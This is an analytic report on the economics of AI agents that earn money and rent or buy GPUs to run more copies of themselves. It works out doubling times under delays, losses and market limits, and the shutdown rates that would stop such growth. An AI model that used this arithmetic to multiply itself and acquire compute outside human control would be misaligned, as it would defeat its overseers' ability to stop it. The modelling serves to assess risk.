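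Even when machines are available, a small customer can soon reach an account limit. Runpod limits each customer's total spending to $80 an hour by default, enough for 29 H100s at $2.74 each, and customers have to ask for more. A population that started with one copy and pooled its earnings would reach 29 in about five weeks on the reference terms, or in about four days if it paid only an hour in advance. It would then need $3,480 of paid work a day, and twice that after the next doubling.

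## How much slower is growth if agents buy their hardware?

Agents that buy their own H100s would take about 8.4 months to double in number, compared with six and a half days for agents that rent by the week. This assumes that a copy still earns an average of $5.00 an hour, that an H100 installed in a working server costs $40,000, and that power and hosting cost 50 cents an hour:

- **Margin:** $5.00 − $0.50 = $4.50 an hour.
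- **Capital per copy:** $40,000.
- **Payback period:** $40,000 ÷ $4.50 = 8,889 hours, or 12.2 months.
- **Doubling time:** 0.69 × 12.2 = 8.4 months.

Growth is about 39 times slower if agents buy their hardware. Owning the GPU roughly doubles the margin, from $2.26 to $4.50 an hour, but raises the capital needed per copy 78-fold, from $510 to $40,000. For the price of one H100, an agent could start 78 rented copies, which together would make about $176 an hour.

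The $40,000 is close to the median asking price per GPU in a new server. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000–$35,000 for the card without the server, networking and cooling. The running cost is less certain but matters less. If power and hosting cost $1 an hour, the doubling time would rise to 9.5 months. Buying refurbished servers instead, at $30,750 per GPU, would cut it to 6.5 months.

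An agent renting one GPU would need 16 years to save the $320,000 for its first eight-GPU server, while a hundred such agents pooling their profits could save that much in about two months.

### GPUs with a limited life

So far the GPUs have lasted forever. Suppose instead that each one works for a time L and is then worthless. If the population grows at a steady rate r and buys B copies an hour now, it bought e^(−ra) times as many a hours ago. Every GPU bought within the last L hours still works, so the number running is

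N = B (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

The population spends its whole margin, mN, on new copies at K dollars each, so mN = KB. Substituting for N, and writing T for K/m, gives

rT = 1 − e^(−rL)

This has a positive solution for r only if L is greater than T, because a GPU that stops working before it has paid for itself can't pay for its replacement. When L is greater than T, you can find r with a few guesses.

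If the payback period is 12.2 months and GPUs last five years, replacing them raises the doubling time only from 8.4 months to 8.5. The GPUs that retire today were bought five years ago, when the population was less than 1% of its present size, so less than 1% of new purchases are replacements. If GPUs last 18 months, 43% of purchases are replacements and the doubling time is about 15 months.

In population biology, this is a special case of the Euler–Lotka equation, which relates a population's growth rate to the ages at which its members reproduce and die:

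1 = ∫ e^(−ra) l(a) b(a) da

Here l(a) is the share of individuals that survive to age a, b(a) is the rate at which survivors of that age have offspring, and the integral runs over all ages. For GPUs, l(a) is 1 up to age L and 0 afterwards, and b(a) is 1/T at every age. The factor e^(−ra) gives late offspring less weight because they join a larger population and add proportionally less to it.

Investors solve the same equation to find a project's internal rate of return, the interest rate at which its future income is worth what it costs today. A GPU's rate of return is therefore also the fastest rate at which its owner can increase their number of GPUs without outside money. Nishball and colleagues modelled a cloud company that buys GB300s and rents them out on contracts of a year or less. Its return was 40.7% a year, enough to double its number of GPUs about every two years. SemiAnalysis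 puts the usual return on five-year contracts with AI laboratories in the "teens", and at 15% the number of GPUs would double every five years.

### Renting the GPU out

An owner without an agent that earns $5.00 an hour could rent the GPU to other people. At $2.74 an hour and 90% occupancy, it would bring in an average of $2.47 an hour, or $1.97 after power and hosting. The payback period would be 28 months and, with a five-year life, the doubling time would be 23 months.

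| Working life of the GPU | Doubling time, agent earning $5.00 an hour | Doubling time, GPU rented out at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never | Never |
| 18 months | 14.8 months | Never |
| 2 years | 10.7 months | Never |
| 3 years | 9.0 months | 46 months |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 23 months |
| 8 years | 8.4 months | 20 months |
| Forever | 8.4 months | 19 months |

How long the hardware lasts matters much more when the margin is thin. If GPUs last three years instead of five, the agents take only two more weeks to double, but an owner who rents out GPUs takes almost two more years.

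A real GPU's earnings are more likely to decline each year than to stop on a particular day. Suppose each GPU's margin falls by 30% a year as it ages, while new ones start at the full margin. The growth rate is then 1/T minus 0.36 a year, the continuous equivalent of a 30% annual decline. The agents would double in 13 months. The owner who rents GPUs out would need more than nine years, because the decline would cancel most of the growth.

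### How long GPUs keep their value

Companies spread the price of their hardware over its estimated life as depreciation, so a longer estimate lowers each year's cost and raises reported profit. Nebius extended the estimated life of its servers from four years to five at the start of 2026. On the old basis, its operating loss for the second quarter would have been about $241 million instead of $176 million, according to *Nebius Group N.V.* (2026), a research note compiled from the company's filings. The change moved no cash, so it didn't affect how many GPUs Nebius could afford. The growth equation depends on how long the hardware actually keeps earning, and people in the industry disagree about that.

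In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry claimed that the largest cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he reasoned that the companies assume their hardware will last five or six years, but Nvidia releases a new design about every year. In 2024 an unnamed Google architect estimated that a data-centre GPU lasts only one to three years in service.

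A GPU that still works can lose money once newer chips are available. If a new chip does 50% more work, a competitor who owns one can charge less, and the price of compute may fall below what the old chip costs to run. The owner could try to sell the old chip, but Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* points out that everyone else may be selling at the same time.

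Bitcoin mining machines had an estimated economic life of 16 months, although mining companies depreciated them over five years (DSHR's Blog, *Depreciation*, 2025). If GPUs had the same economic life, the agents in the example would take 19 months to double. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because Bitcoin miners compete for rewards that don't increase when they add machines, so each faster machine takes income from the older ones. Demand for AI computing, by contrast, has so far grown along with supply.

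Rental contracts and prices in 2026 support the longer estimates. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. When an earlier contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Asianet Newsable reports that Andreessen Horowitz found rents for every GPU model it tracked to be 9% to 143% higher than they would be if GPUs lost their value evenly over six years. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

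This is partly because new chips can't easily replace old ones in the same building. Older data centres can supply and cool about 20 kilowatts per rack. An air-cooled A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, but a full rack of GB200s or GB300s draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. An operator with an old building may therefore have no better use for its power than running old GPUs.

Many of the optimists sell or own GPUs. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a cycle once thought to last four years probably lasts eight or more. More importantly, the strong prices come from a shortage, and a GPU bought in 2026 has to keep earning after the shortage ends. Five years is a reasonable assumption, but the A100's record doesn't guarantee it. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* attributes most of a GPU's economic depreciation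 to obsolescence, which is extremely hard to predict.

#### Resale

An owner who can sell old GPUs recovers part of their cost. If each one sells for a share s of its purchase price at the end of its life, the equation becomes

rT (1 − s e^(−rL)) = 1 − e^(−rL)

If a GPU has an 18-month life, selling it at the end for half its purchase price cuts the doubling time from 14.8 months to 10.2. Selling it for the full price cuts the doubling time to 8.4 months, the same as if the GPU lasted forever.

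Used GPUs have sold at good prices. Barkr's (2026) index of second-hand prices, which compares each GPU model only with itself, was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. According to Multiplayer.it, Silicon Data put the resale price of a B200 at 158% of its original price. But Spheron reported in July that the H100's second-hand price had softened as more Blackwell chips arrived.

Rising resale prices help a growing population of agents less than they seem to, because they make the next GPU more expensive as well as making the ones it already owns more valuable. If hardware prices rose by 58% and earnings stayed the same, the payback period would also rise by 58%.

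### Borrowing to buy

Debt speeds up growth because the owner has to save only part of the price. Suppose a lender provides 70% of the $40,000 at 12% a year, so that each copy needs $12,000 of the owner's money. Interest on the other $28,000 comes to 38 cents an hour, which leaves a margin of $4.12 an hour. The payback period on the owner's money is four months and the doubling time is 2.8 months.

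That leaves out repaying the loan. With equal monthly payments over three years, interest and repayments together come to $930 a month, or $1.27 an hour, and the doubling time is 3.5 months. Borrowing helps as long as the GPU's own rate of return is higher than the interest rate.

Debt also magnifies losses. If the price of an H100 halves soon after the purchase, an owner without debt loses half the money. The borrower has a GPU worth $20,000 and a debt of $28,000, so it has lost its original $12,000 and another $8,000. If average revenue falls to $1.50 an hour per GPU, the owner without debt still makes $1.00 an hour, but the borrower is 27 cents short.

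A loan of 70% is normal in the industry. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders typically provide 70 to 80% of the hardware's value and want the project's cash income to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. The agent in the example would have a ratio of 3.5, well above the minimum. An owner who rented the GPU out at $2.74 would have a ratio of 1.5, but at March's one-year price of $2.35 it would be 1.27, just below the minimum.

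An agent would struggle to get the loan anyway, because lenders also want a long contract with a financially strong customer, or a guarantee from one. CoreWeave borrowed at 5.9% for a project backed by Meta, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. In August, CoreWeave had to accept a total cost of 10.44% on a term loan, according to *Nebius Group N.V.* A new agent without contracts or a track record would probably pay more than 12%, if it could borrow at all.

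Nvidia has started to provide guarantees itself. Nishball and colleagues describe a scheme in which it promises to rent a cloud company's GPUs at agreed minimum prices, usually for six years, in return for a share of any income above the minimum. In their model, the guarantee lowers the annual return on short-term rentals from 40.7% to 25.4%, which lengthens the doubling time from two years to three, but without it the company might not get a loan. In a separate programme, NVIDIA (2026) offers in some cases to support the resale value of up to 25% of a project. Lenders seem less confident than Huang that GPUs last eight years.

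### How fast real GPU owners grow

Neoclouds are the closest real comparison because they buy GPUs and reinvest heavily. Some have grown faster than the debt-free agents in the example. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that revenue from Nebius's AI cloud rose 514% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That is a 6.14-fold increase, which gives a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 6.14, or about 4.6 months.

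| Company and measure | Increase | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, AI cloud revenue, second quarter | 514% | 1 year | 4.6 months |
| Nebius, AI cloud revenue, third quarter | 643% | 1 year | 4.1 months |
| Nebius, third quarter without one-off income | About 395% | 1 year | 5.2 months |
| CoreWeave, revenue, third quarter | 168% | 1 year | 8.4 months |
| CoreWeave, active power | About 100% | 9 months | About 9 months |

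The 643% comes from RTTNews' *Nebius Posts Narrower Loss In Q3* (2026). It overstates the trend, because about $325 million of the quarter's revenue was non-recurring, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). Without that income, AI cloud revenue rose only 13% from the second quarter, assuming that quarter had no non-recurring revenue.

Revenue also rises when prices do, even if a company adds no GPUs. Nebius's average price per GPU-hour rose by more than 20% in the third quarter. The electrical power CoreWeave uses is a better measure of how much hardware it runs. CoreWeave (2026) reports that this doubled in the nine months to the end of September, to over 1.7 gigawatts. Nine months is close to the 8.4 months in the purchase example, but the match is a coincidence, since CoreWeave relied on outside money and the agents don't.

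Neither company could have grown nearly this fast on its own earnings. Nebius (2026) reports capital spending of $15.4 billion in the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $1.96 billion. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $832 million, about 5% of that spending. CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter was $207 million and its net interest expense was $846 million, yet it planned to spend $37–39 billion on capital projects over the year.

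Lenders, shareholders and customers supplied the rest. *Nebius Group N.V.* reports that Nebius's debt rose from $4.1 billion to $8.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and that it raised $4.8 billion from shares and warrants. Nebius took on another $5.75 billion of debt in the third quarter, according to ABC Money's *Nebius Q3 2026 earnings beat forecasts, shares still fall 9%* (2026). CoreWeave owes about $47 billion. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates.

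Customers' advance payments may matter even more than debt. In the first half of 2026, almost all of Nebius's $4.5 billion in operating cash flow came from advance payments for computing. In the third quarter, advance payments on new contracts exceeded the capital spending those contracts required. With contracts like these, Nebius can expand as fast as it finds customers, chips and power. For 2027, it expects advance payments and contract-backed loans to cover 75 to 85% of its $40 to 45 billion in capital spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End* (2026).

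#### Payback claims

Huang estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion and brings in revenue of around $40 billion a year, which implies a payback period of 15 months. Elon Musk claims a payback period of less than a year for SpaceX. Nebius gives 19 months for its newest contracts of one to three years, down from 22 months.

At least some of these periods, which look close to the agent's 12 months, leave out running costs. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026) describes the Nebius figure as based on revenue. If about half of the revenue is left after operating costs, as in Nebius's AI cloud in recent quarters, payback takes around three years. If the GPUs last five years, their number would then double in about three years without outside money.

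The short seller Jim Chanos, who bets against companies he thinks are overvalued, puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital much lower, at 2 to 3%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). At that rate, the business would take 23 to 35 years to double by reinvesting its profits. His figure probably understates the return on a finished data centre, because CoreWeave is in the middle of a huge expansion and has paid for equipment that isn't earning yet.

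### When buying makes sense

Buying hardware makes an agent grow faster than renting only when rent would take nearly all of its revenue. If the agent earns $5.00 an hour and pays rent a week in advance, the rent would have to exceed $4.90 an hour for buying to give the shorter doubling time.

Buying can be profitable for agents that earn too little to rent. Spread over five years, a $40,000 GPU costs 91 cents an hour, or $1.41 with power and hosting. An agent that earns an average of $2.00 an hour would lose money on a GPU rented at $2.74 an hour, but could recover the price of one it owned in 37 months. It would have to get the first $40,000 from somebody else.

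If the agent can rent by the hour, it pays $2.74 an hour only when it has work, while a GPU it owns costs $1.41 an hour even when idle. Buying is then cheaper if the GPU is busy more than 52% of the time over five years, or more than 74% if the GPU lasts only three years. Spheron, which rents out GPUs and so has an interest in the answer, puts the threshold at roughly 60% over several years.

Buying makes most sense for agents that already have as much work as they can find. Another rented copy would sit idle, but replacing a rented GPU with an owned one saves $2.24 an hour. That recovers the $40,000 in about two years, and it protects the agents if rents rise. A group of 29 rented copies, the most that Runpod's default spending limit allows, makes about $66 an hour. It could buy its first eight-GPU server in under seven months, and the server would add $18 an hour to its profit without any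 new customers.

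## How do launch delays, failures and shutdowns change the doubling time?

In the reference case, a rented copy starts earning as soon as the agent pays for it, never fails and makes the same profit every day. If each copy took a week to start earning, the doubling time would rise from 6.5 days to 10.4. If the population instead lost 5% of its copies a day, the doubling time would be 12.3 days. With both the delay and the losses, it could be as long as 42 days, because each makes the other worse.

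### Launch delay

Suppose a copy starts earning d days after the agent pays for it. As with late payment, what happens today depends on the population d days ago, when it was e^(−rd) times its present size. The copies that start today are the ones it bought then. Without a delay, the population would add 1/T new copies a day for each existing one, where T is the payback period. With the delay, it adds only

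r = e^(−rd) / T, or r e^(rd) = 1/T

Ordinary algebra can't isolate r, because it appears both inside and outside the exponential. But multiplying both sides by d gives

(rd) e^(rd) = d/T

This has the form s e^s = z, and the solution s has a name, the Lambert W function of z, as *On the Positive Effect of Delay on the Rate of Convergence* (2018) explains in a study of systems that react late. In words, W(z) is the number that gives z when you multiply it by e raised to that same number. So rd is W(d/T), and

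r = W(d/T) / d

The same equation appears in *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026), where quantities affect each other after a fixed delay.

In the reference case T is 9.4 days, so a seven-day delay makes d/T equal to 0.744. W(0.744) is 0.467, since 0.467 times e^0.467 is about 0.744. Dividing 0.467 by seven days gives a growth rate of 6.7% a day, down from 10.6% without the delay, so the population doubles every 10.4 days. A population that starts with one copy takes longer to double the first time, 16.4 days, because it has to save for 9.4 days and then wait another seven.

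When z is small, W(z) is almost z, so r is almost 1/T and a short delay barely changes the doubling time. As long as the delay is much shorter than the payback period, each extra hour of delay adds about 0.69 hours to the doubling time.

#### Delay and high margins

The more profitable the copies are, the larger the share of the doubling time that comes from the launch delay. This table shows the reference case at different margins, with capital kept at $510 per copy.

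| Margin per hour | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.49 | 30 days | 35 days |
| $2.26 | 6.5 days | 10.4 days |
| $4.52 | 3.3 days | 6.7 days |
| $22.60 | 16 hours | 3.1 days |
| $226 | 1.6 hours | 1.5 days |

Multiplying the margin by 100 makes growth 100 times as fast if new copies start immediately, but only about seven times as fast if each takes seven days to start. A copy can't pay for anything in its first week, however much it earns afterwards, so extra profit only increases the number of new copies waiting to start.

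Launch delays also slow growth when copies are cheap. An agent that buys tokens needs only $55 per copy, which gave a doubling time of 17 hours at the reference margin with no delay. If each copy took a week to start earning, the doubling time would be 3.2 days. Halving the capital per copy would cut that to 2.5 days, while halving the delay would cut it to 2.2 days.

### What fills the delay

Loading the model takes minutes at most. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. A five-minute start-up would lengthen the reference doubling time by about three and a half minutes.

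Most of this time goes on preparation. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model that took 74 seconds to start. Reading its parameters into the GPU took 7 of those seconds, and compiling the model for the chip took 24. They cut start-up to between 11 and 21 seconds for the models they tested by sharing the results of this preparation between servers. The reduction makes no practical difference to a population that doubles in days, though it matters a lot to a customer waiting for an answer.

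These times don't include downloading the model from the internet. Downloading a 400-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would add 53 minutes, which is still short compared with the payback period.

#### Finding a GPU

The time needed to find a GPU changed a lot during 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, and even OpenAI was short of compute. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute. CoreWeave had begun asking its smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

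In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of GPU clouds, exaggerated in saying that supply had "gone to zero", since customers completed enough H100 rentals in October to produce a price index. The market seems to have turned late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers think some AI startups rented too much. An agent looking for one GPU might have waited months in April and hardly at all in December.

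A four-month wait would raise the reference doubling time to 44 days if the agent had to pay when it placed the order. If it paid only when the machine became available, the wait might not lengthen the doubling time at all, because a growing population could order GPUs now and pay with money it expected to have in four months. The delay in the equation therefore starts at payment, since the agent can use its cash for something else until then.

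The equation also assumes the wait is the same for one GPU as for a thousand. In a real shortage, a larger population would wait longer.

#### Finding customers

Finding customers is probably the longest part of the delay. Sami, for example, found only one paying client in 79 days. A new copy that sells tokens through an established marketplace might find buyers within hours, while one that needs business clients could easily take a month.

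This part of the delay is also the most expensive, because the agent usually pays rent while the GPU is idle. If rent is due from the day of purchase and revenue starts d days later, the cash flows are the same as when customers pay d days late, so the equation for late payment applies instead.

| Delay | Doubling time if rent starts with the first earnings | Doubling time if rent starts at purchase |
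|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | 7.2 days | 8.0 days |
| 7 days | 10.4 days | 15.8 days |
| 14 days | 13.4 days | 24.2 days |
| 30 days | 19.2 days | 43 days |
| 90 days | 36 days | 112 days |

An agent could avoid paying for idle GPUs by finding customers before it rents more. It would add a GPU only when its existing copies had more work than they could do, and the delay would almost disappear. Most businesses expand this way, but the population of copies could then grow only as fast as its orders.

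### Losing copies

Copies can stop earning because the software breaks, a platform closes an account, or somebody shuts them down. If a share q of the copies disappears each day, together with all the capital in them, the population of N copies buys N/T copies a day and loses qN. Its growth rate is therefore

r = 1/T − q

In the reference case, 1/T is 10.6% a day. Losing 5% a day reduces growth to 5.6% a day and raises the doubling time from 6.5 days to 12.3. Risks from different causes add up, so 2% a day from software failures and 3% from closed accounts have the same effect as 5% from either one alone.

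If a copy has the same risk q of being lost every day, its average life is 1/q. Growth stops when q equals 1/T, which is when a copy's average life equals its payback period T, 9.4 days here. The same condition applies to GPUs that wear out.

The effect of losses and launch delays depends on the agents' profit margin. At a margin of 49 cents an hour, a population of agents grows 2.3% a day before losses, so it would shrink if it lost 5% of its copies a day. A one-week launch delay would raise its doubling time only from 30 days to 35. At a margin of $22.60 an hour, the population could lose 5% of its copies every day and barely slow down, but a one-week delay would make its doubling time nearly five times as long.

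There is little evidence about real loss rates. In the unverified story of Sami, one of six agents was still running after about five months, which implies a loss rate of 1.2% a day. That would raise the reference doubling time to only 7.3 days. Six agents are too few for a reliable estimate, and some may have run out of money, which the model already includes as a low margin.

#### Refunds

The formula assumes that the agent loses everything it paid for a copy. But $460 of the $510 in the reference case is a week's rent held as a deposit. If the provider returned the deposit whenever a copy stopped, each loss would cost only the $50 for setup. The general formula is

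r = 1/T − (1 − s) q

where s is the share of capital that the agent gets back. With a refund, losing 5% of copies a day gives a doubling time of 6.8 days, almost the same as losing none. The damage therefore depends on how much money disappears with each copy, and a high failure rate is cheap if the agent can restart each failed copy at once for very little.

#### Reproduction numbers

An outbreak dies out if its reproduction number, the average number of people that one case infects, stays below one. The equivalent for copies is their average life divided by the payback period. At a loss rate of 5% a day, the average copy lasts 20 days and pays for 2.1 others.

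The doubling time depends on how soon copies buy others, as well as on the reproduction number. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* assumes that every infection takes the same average time to pass on, and estimates the growth rate by dividing the natural logarithm of the reproduction number by that time. For the copies, this method gives a doubling time of 18.4 days instead of 12.3. This estimate is too long because a copy pays for half of its expected offspring in its first 14 days, and those early copies soon buy others.

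*The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* uses the full range of times and gives less weight to later infections, as the Euler–Lotka equation does for births. Applying that method to the copies gives exactly 1/T − q.

#### Shared and separate losses

A growth rate is an average, so a small population can easily die out even when the rate is positive. At a loss rate of 5% a day, a lone copy has a 38% chance of failing before it has earned enough to pay for a second copy.

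Separate failures are unlikely to wipe out a large population, but a failure that affects every copy still could. Suppose a population has a 5% chance each day of losing all its copies, instead of losing 5% of them each day. The expected number of copies still grows by 5.6% a day, doubling every 12.3 days. But after 90 days, only about 1% of such populations would still exist, and those few would be very large. The expected doubling time therefore describes almost no actual population, because a typical one doubles every 6.5 days until it loses all its copies.

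### Failed launches

Some copies never earn anything. If a share p of launches succeeds, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average for each working copy. If each failed launch loses all its capital, the cost of a working copy rises from K to K/p, and the payback period and doubling time are also multiplied by 1/p.

In the optimistic model of an agent with an AI checker, 16% of attempts to set up a business succeed. At that rate, a working copy in the reference case would cost $3,190 instead of $510. Its payback period would be 59 days, and the population would double every 41 days.

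For launches that cost $510, 41 days is an upper bound on the doubling time, because a failed launch rarely wastes the full amount. When setup fails, the agent can use the rest of the week's GPU rental for another attempt. If each failure costs only the $50 for setup, a working copy costs $773 and the doubling time is 9.9 days. The true doubling time would lie between 9.9 and 41 days, depending largely on how long the GPU sits idle before the agent gives up on a launch.

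With the formula behind the 16%, half of the failed attempts at a 160-hour setup go wrong in the first 28 hours of work, so an agent might give up quite early if it notices the mistake. But an agent that misunderstands customers' needs in the first hour could spend weeks building a service nobody buys before it notices.

Later launches should also succeed more often than early ones. The 16% is for starting a business from nothing, but a second copy can join one that already has a reputation and clients. That advantage disappears if the first market is full and each copy has to sell something new.

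The bound accounts only for failure and assumes the cost of each attempt is right. If a proper attempt cost thousands of dollars in tokens, as in the optimistic model, doubling would take far longer than 41 days.

### Uneven earnings

A population that grows by 30% one day and shrinks by 30% the next ends up at 1.3 × 0.7, or 91%, of its original size, although its average daily percentage change was zero. It has shrunk by about 4.5% a day.

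The standard deviation of these daily changes is 30%, so their variance is 0.3², or 9%, and the daily loss is half of that. This holds approximately for other patterns too. If σ is the standard deviation of daily growth, then

typical growth rate ≈ average growth rate − σ²/2

If growth averages 10.6% a day with a standard deviation of 30%, the typical growth rate is 6.1% a day, so the doubling time is 11.3 days rather than the 6.5 days it would be without the variation.

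"Typical" here means the median, which half of all such populations would exceed. After 90 days, the median population would have grown about 250-fold. The average growth would be about 14,000-fold, because a few very lucky populations would be enormous. A growth forecast based on average earnings would therefore match the average but be far too high for most populations.

This reduction applies in full only if all the copies have their good and bad days together. If their results are independent and they pool their money, one copy's bad day is usually offset by another's good day. With 100 copies, a standard deviation of 30% for each copy becomes 3% for the population. Half the variance is then 0.045% a day, so the doubling time is still about 6.5 days.

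Copies of the same agent probably share much of their luck, because they run the same model and sell the same kind of work. A competitor's price cut or a rent increase affects all of them at once. If shared events caused 30% of the variance in each copy's growth, a large population would double in about 7.5 days.

A standard deviation of 30% is also very high for a renter. In the reference case, a GPU that worked all day would earn $150 and make a profit of $84, or 17% of the price of a new copy. On a day without work, the agent would lose $66 in rent, or 13%. Utilisation averages 80%, so the most uneven pattern possible is four full days for every empty one. Even if every copy had the same empty days, the standard deviation would be 12% and the doubling time would rise only to 7.0 days. To reach 30%, the population would also need large swings in the price of its work, or occasional disasters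 that destroyed many copies at once.

### Combined effects

Together, launch delays and failures lengthen the doubling time by more than the sum of their separate effects. A seven-day launch delay alone adds 3.9 days to the reference doubling time, and a loss rate of 5% a day alone adds 5.8. With both, if waiting copies fail as often as working ones, the growth rate is W(d/T)/d − q. This is 6.7% minus 5%, or 1.7% a day, so the doubling time is 42 days. If copies can fail only after they start earning, it is about 20 days.

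A delay also lowers the loss rate needed to stop growth. Without a delay, a provider or authority would have to shut down 10.6% of the copies in the reference population each day to hold it steady. With a seven-day delay, 6.7% a day would be enough, provided the shutdowns included copies that hadn't started earning.

The table ranks the problems by the resulting doubling time. Their sizes are assumptions, except for the loading time, so a longer delay or a lower loss rate would change the order.

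| Change to the reference case | Growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 6.5 days |
| Five minutes to load the model | 10.6% | 6.5 days |
| 5% of copies lost per day, deposits refunded | 10.1% | 6.8 days |
| Four full days of work for every empty one, shared by all copies | 9.9% | 7.0 days |
| 16% of launches succeed, failures waste only the setup cost | 7.0% | 9.9 days |
| Seven-day delay, rent starts with the first earnings | 6.7% | 10.4 days |
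| Shared swings in growth with a standard deviation of 30% | 6.1% | 11.3 days |
| 5% of copies lost per day, with all their capital | 5.6% | 12.3 days |
| Seven-day delay, rent starts at purchase | 4.4% | 15.8 days |
| 16% of launches succeed, failures waste all their capital | 1.7% | 41 days |
| Seven-day delay and 5% of all copies lost per day | 1.7% | 42 days |
| The same, and 16% of launches succeed, failures waste all their capital | −3.5% | Never; halves every 20 days |

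## How long could a constant doubling time last?

At the reference doubling time of 6.5 days, a single copy would multiply into enough copies to need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half months. After a year, 56 doublings would have produced about 70 quadrillion copies, more than a billion for each chip. Long before that, the agents would have pushed up the price of GPUs or pushed down the price of their own work, and better models might also have made the work cheaper.

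### The world's stock of GPUs

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The estimate weights each chip by its peak speed, so a B200 counts as more than one H100. Because installation takes time, probably only about 16 million were running by then. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow two- to threefold in 2026. If it tripled again, about 48 million would be running by the end of 2026.

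By the smooth formula, one copy that started on 1 January 2027 would become 48 million copies by 16 June. If the stock of AI chips were still 16 million, the agents would run out of chips on 6 June. Tripling the world's supply of AI chips therefore adds only ten days of growth.

Most of these chips are not available to a new customer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent some of it out, but often to large AI companies. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five leading AI developers were using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, including 1.7 million used by OpenAI. But if agents could never get more than 1% of the 48 million, they would reach that limit in the first days of May, only six weeks earlier.

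The supply of new chips could become a problem at around the same time. Growth from 16 million to 48 million H100-equivalents in a year adds about 88,000 a day. A population that doubles every 6.5 days grows by about 11% a day, so at about 800,000 copies it would take all the new supply. To keep doubling, it would have to outbid customers who already had GPUs.

After that, the agents could grow quickly only by taking a larger share of the stock. Once their share stopped rising, they could double no faster than the stock, which would double every 7.6 months if it tripled every year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of AI development, projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, which would give a doubling time of 10.3 months.

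A population that grows more slowly could keep doubling for longer. With a seven-day launch delay and a loss rate of 5% a day, the doubling time was 42 days, and a population that started from one copy would take about 3.6 years to catch up with a GPU stock that tripled every year. Customers would probably become scarce before GPUs did.

### Selling more work lowers its price

Suppose rivals already supply M units of the work that the agents sell, where one unit is as much as one copy can do. When N copies join the market, sellers have to lower their prices to find buyers for the extra work. A simple model of this is

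R = R₀ ((M + N)/M)^(−1/e)

where R₀ is revenue per GPU-hour before the agents arrive, and e is the price elasticity of demand. If the price falls by 1%, customers buy about e% more. When e is 1, customers spend the same total amount at any price, so the agents can earn money only at their rivals' expense. When e is 2, lower prices attract enough new business that total spending rises.

Growth stops when average revenue, uR, falls to the rent, c. Solving for N gives

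N = M ((uR₀/c)^e − 1)

In the reference case, uR₀/c is $5.00 divided by $2.74, or 1.82. The population therefore stops growing at 0.82 M if e is 1 and at 2.3 M if e is 2. The limit doesn't depend on K, the capital per copy, so cheaper copies would get the agents there sooner but wouldn't raise it.

The doubling time lengthens well before the limit, because a small price cut removes a much larger share of the margin. This table gives the doubling time at the population's current growth rate.

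| Copies as a share of rivals' supply | Doubling time if e = 1 | Doubling time if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 10% | 8.2 days | 7.3 days |
| 20% | 10.3 days | 8.1 days |
| 40% | 17.7 days | 9.9 days |
| 60% | 38 days | 12.2 days |
| 80% | 390 days | 14.9 days |
| 200% | Losing money | 100 days |

In both columns, the doubling time is already twice its original length when the population reaches about a third of its limit.

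For example, if rivals supply as much work as 10,000 copies could do and e equals 1, the limit is about 8,200 copies. In the smooth version of the model, the number of copies grows from one to half the limit in 90 days and to 90% of it in 123 days. At a constant doubling time, it would reach 90% in 84 days. The growth curve is S-shaped but looks almost exactly exponential for the first two months, so the slowdown would be hard to predict from early data.

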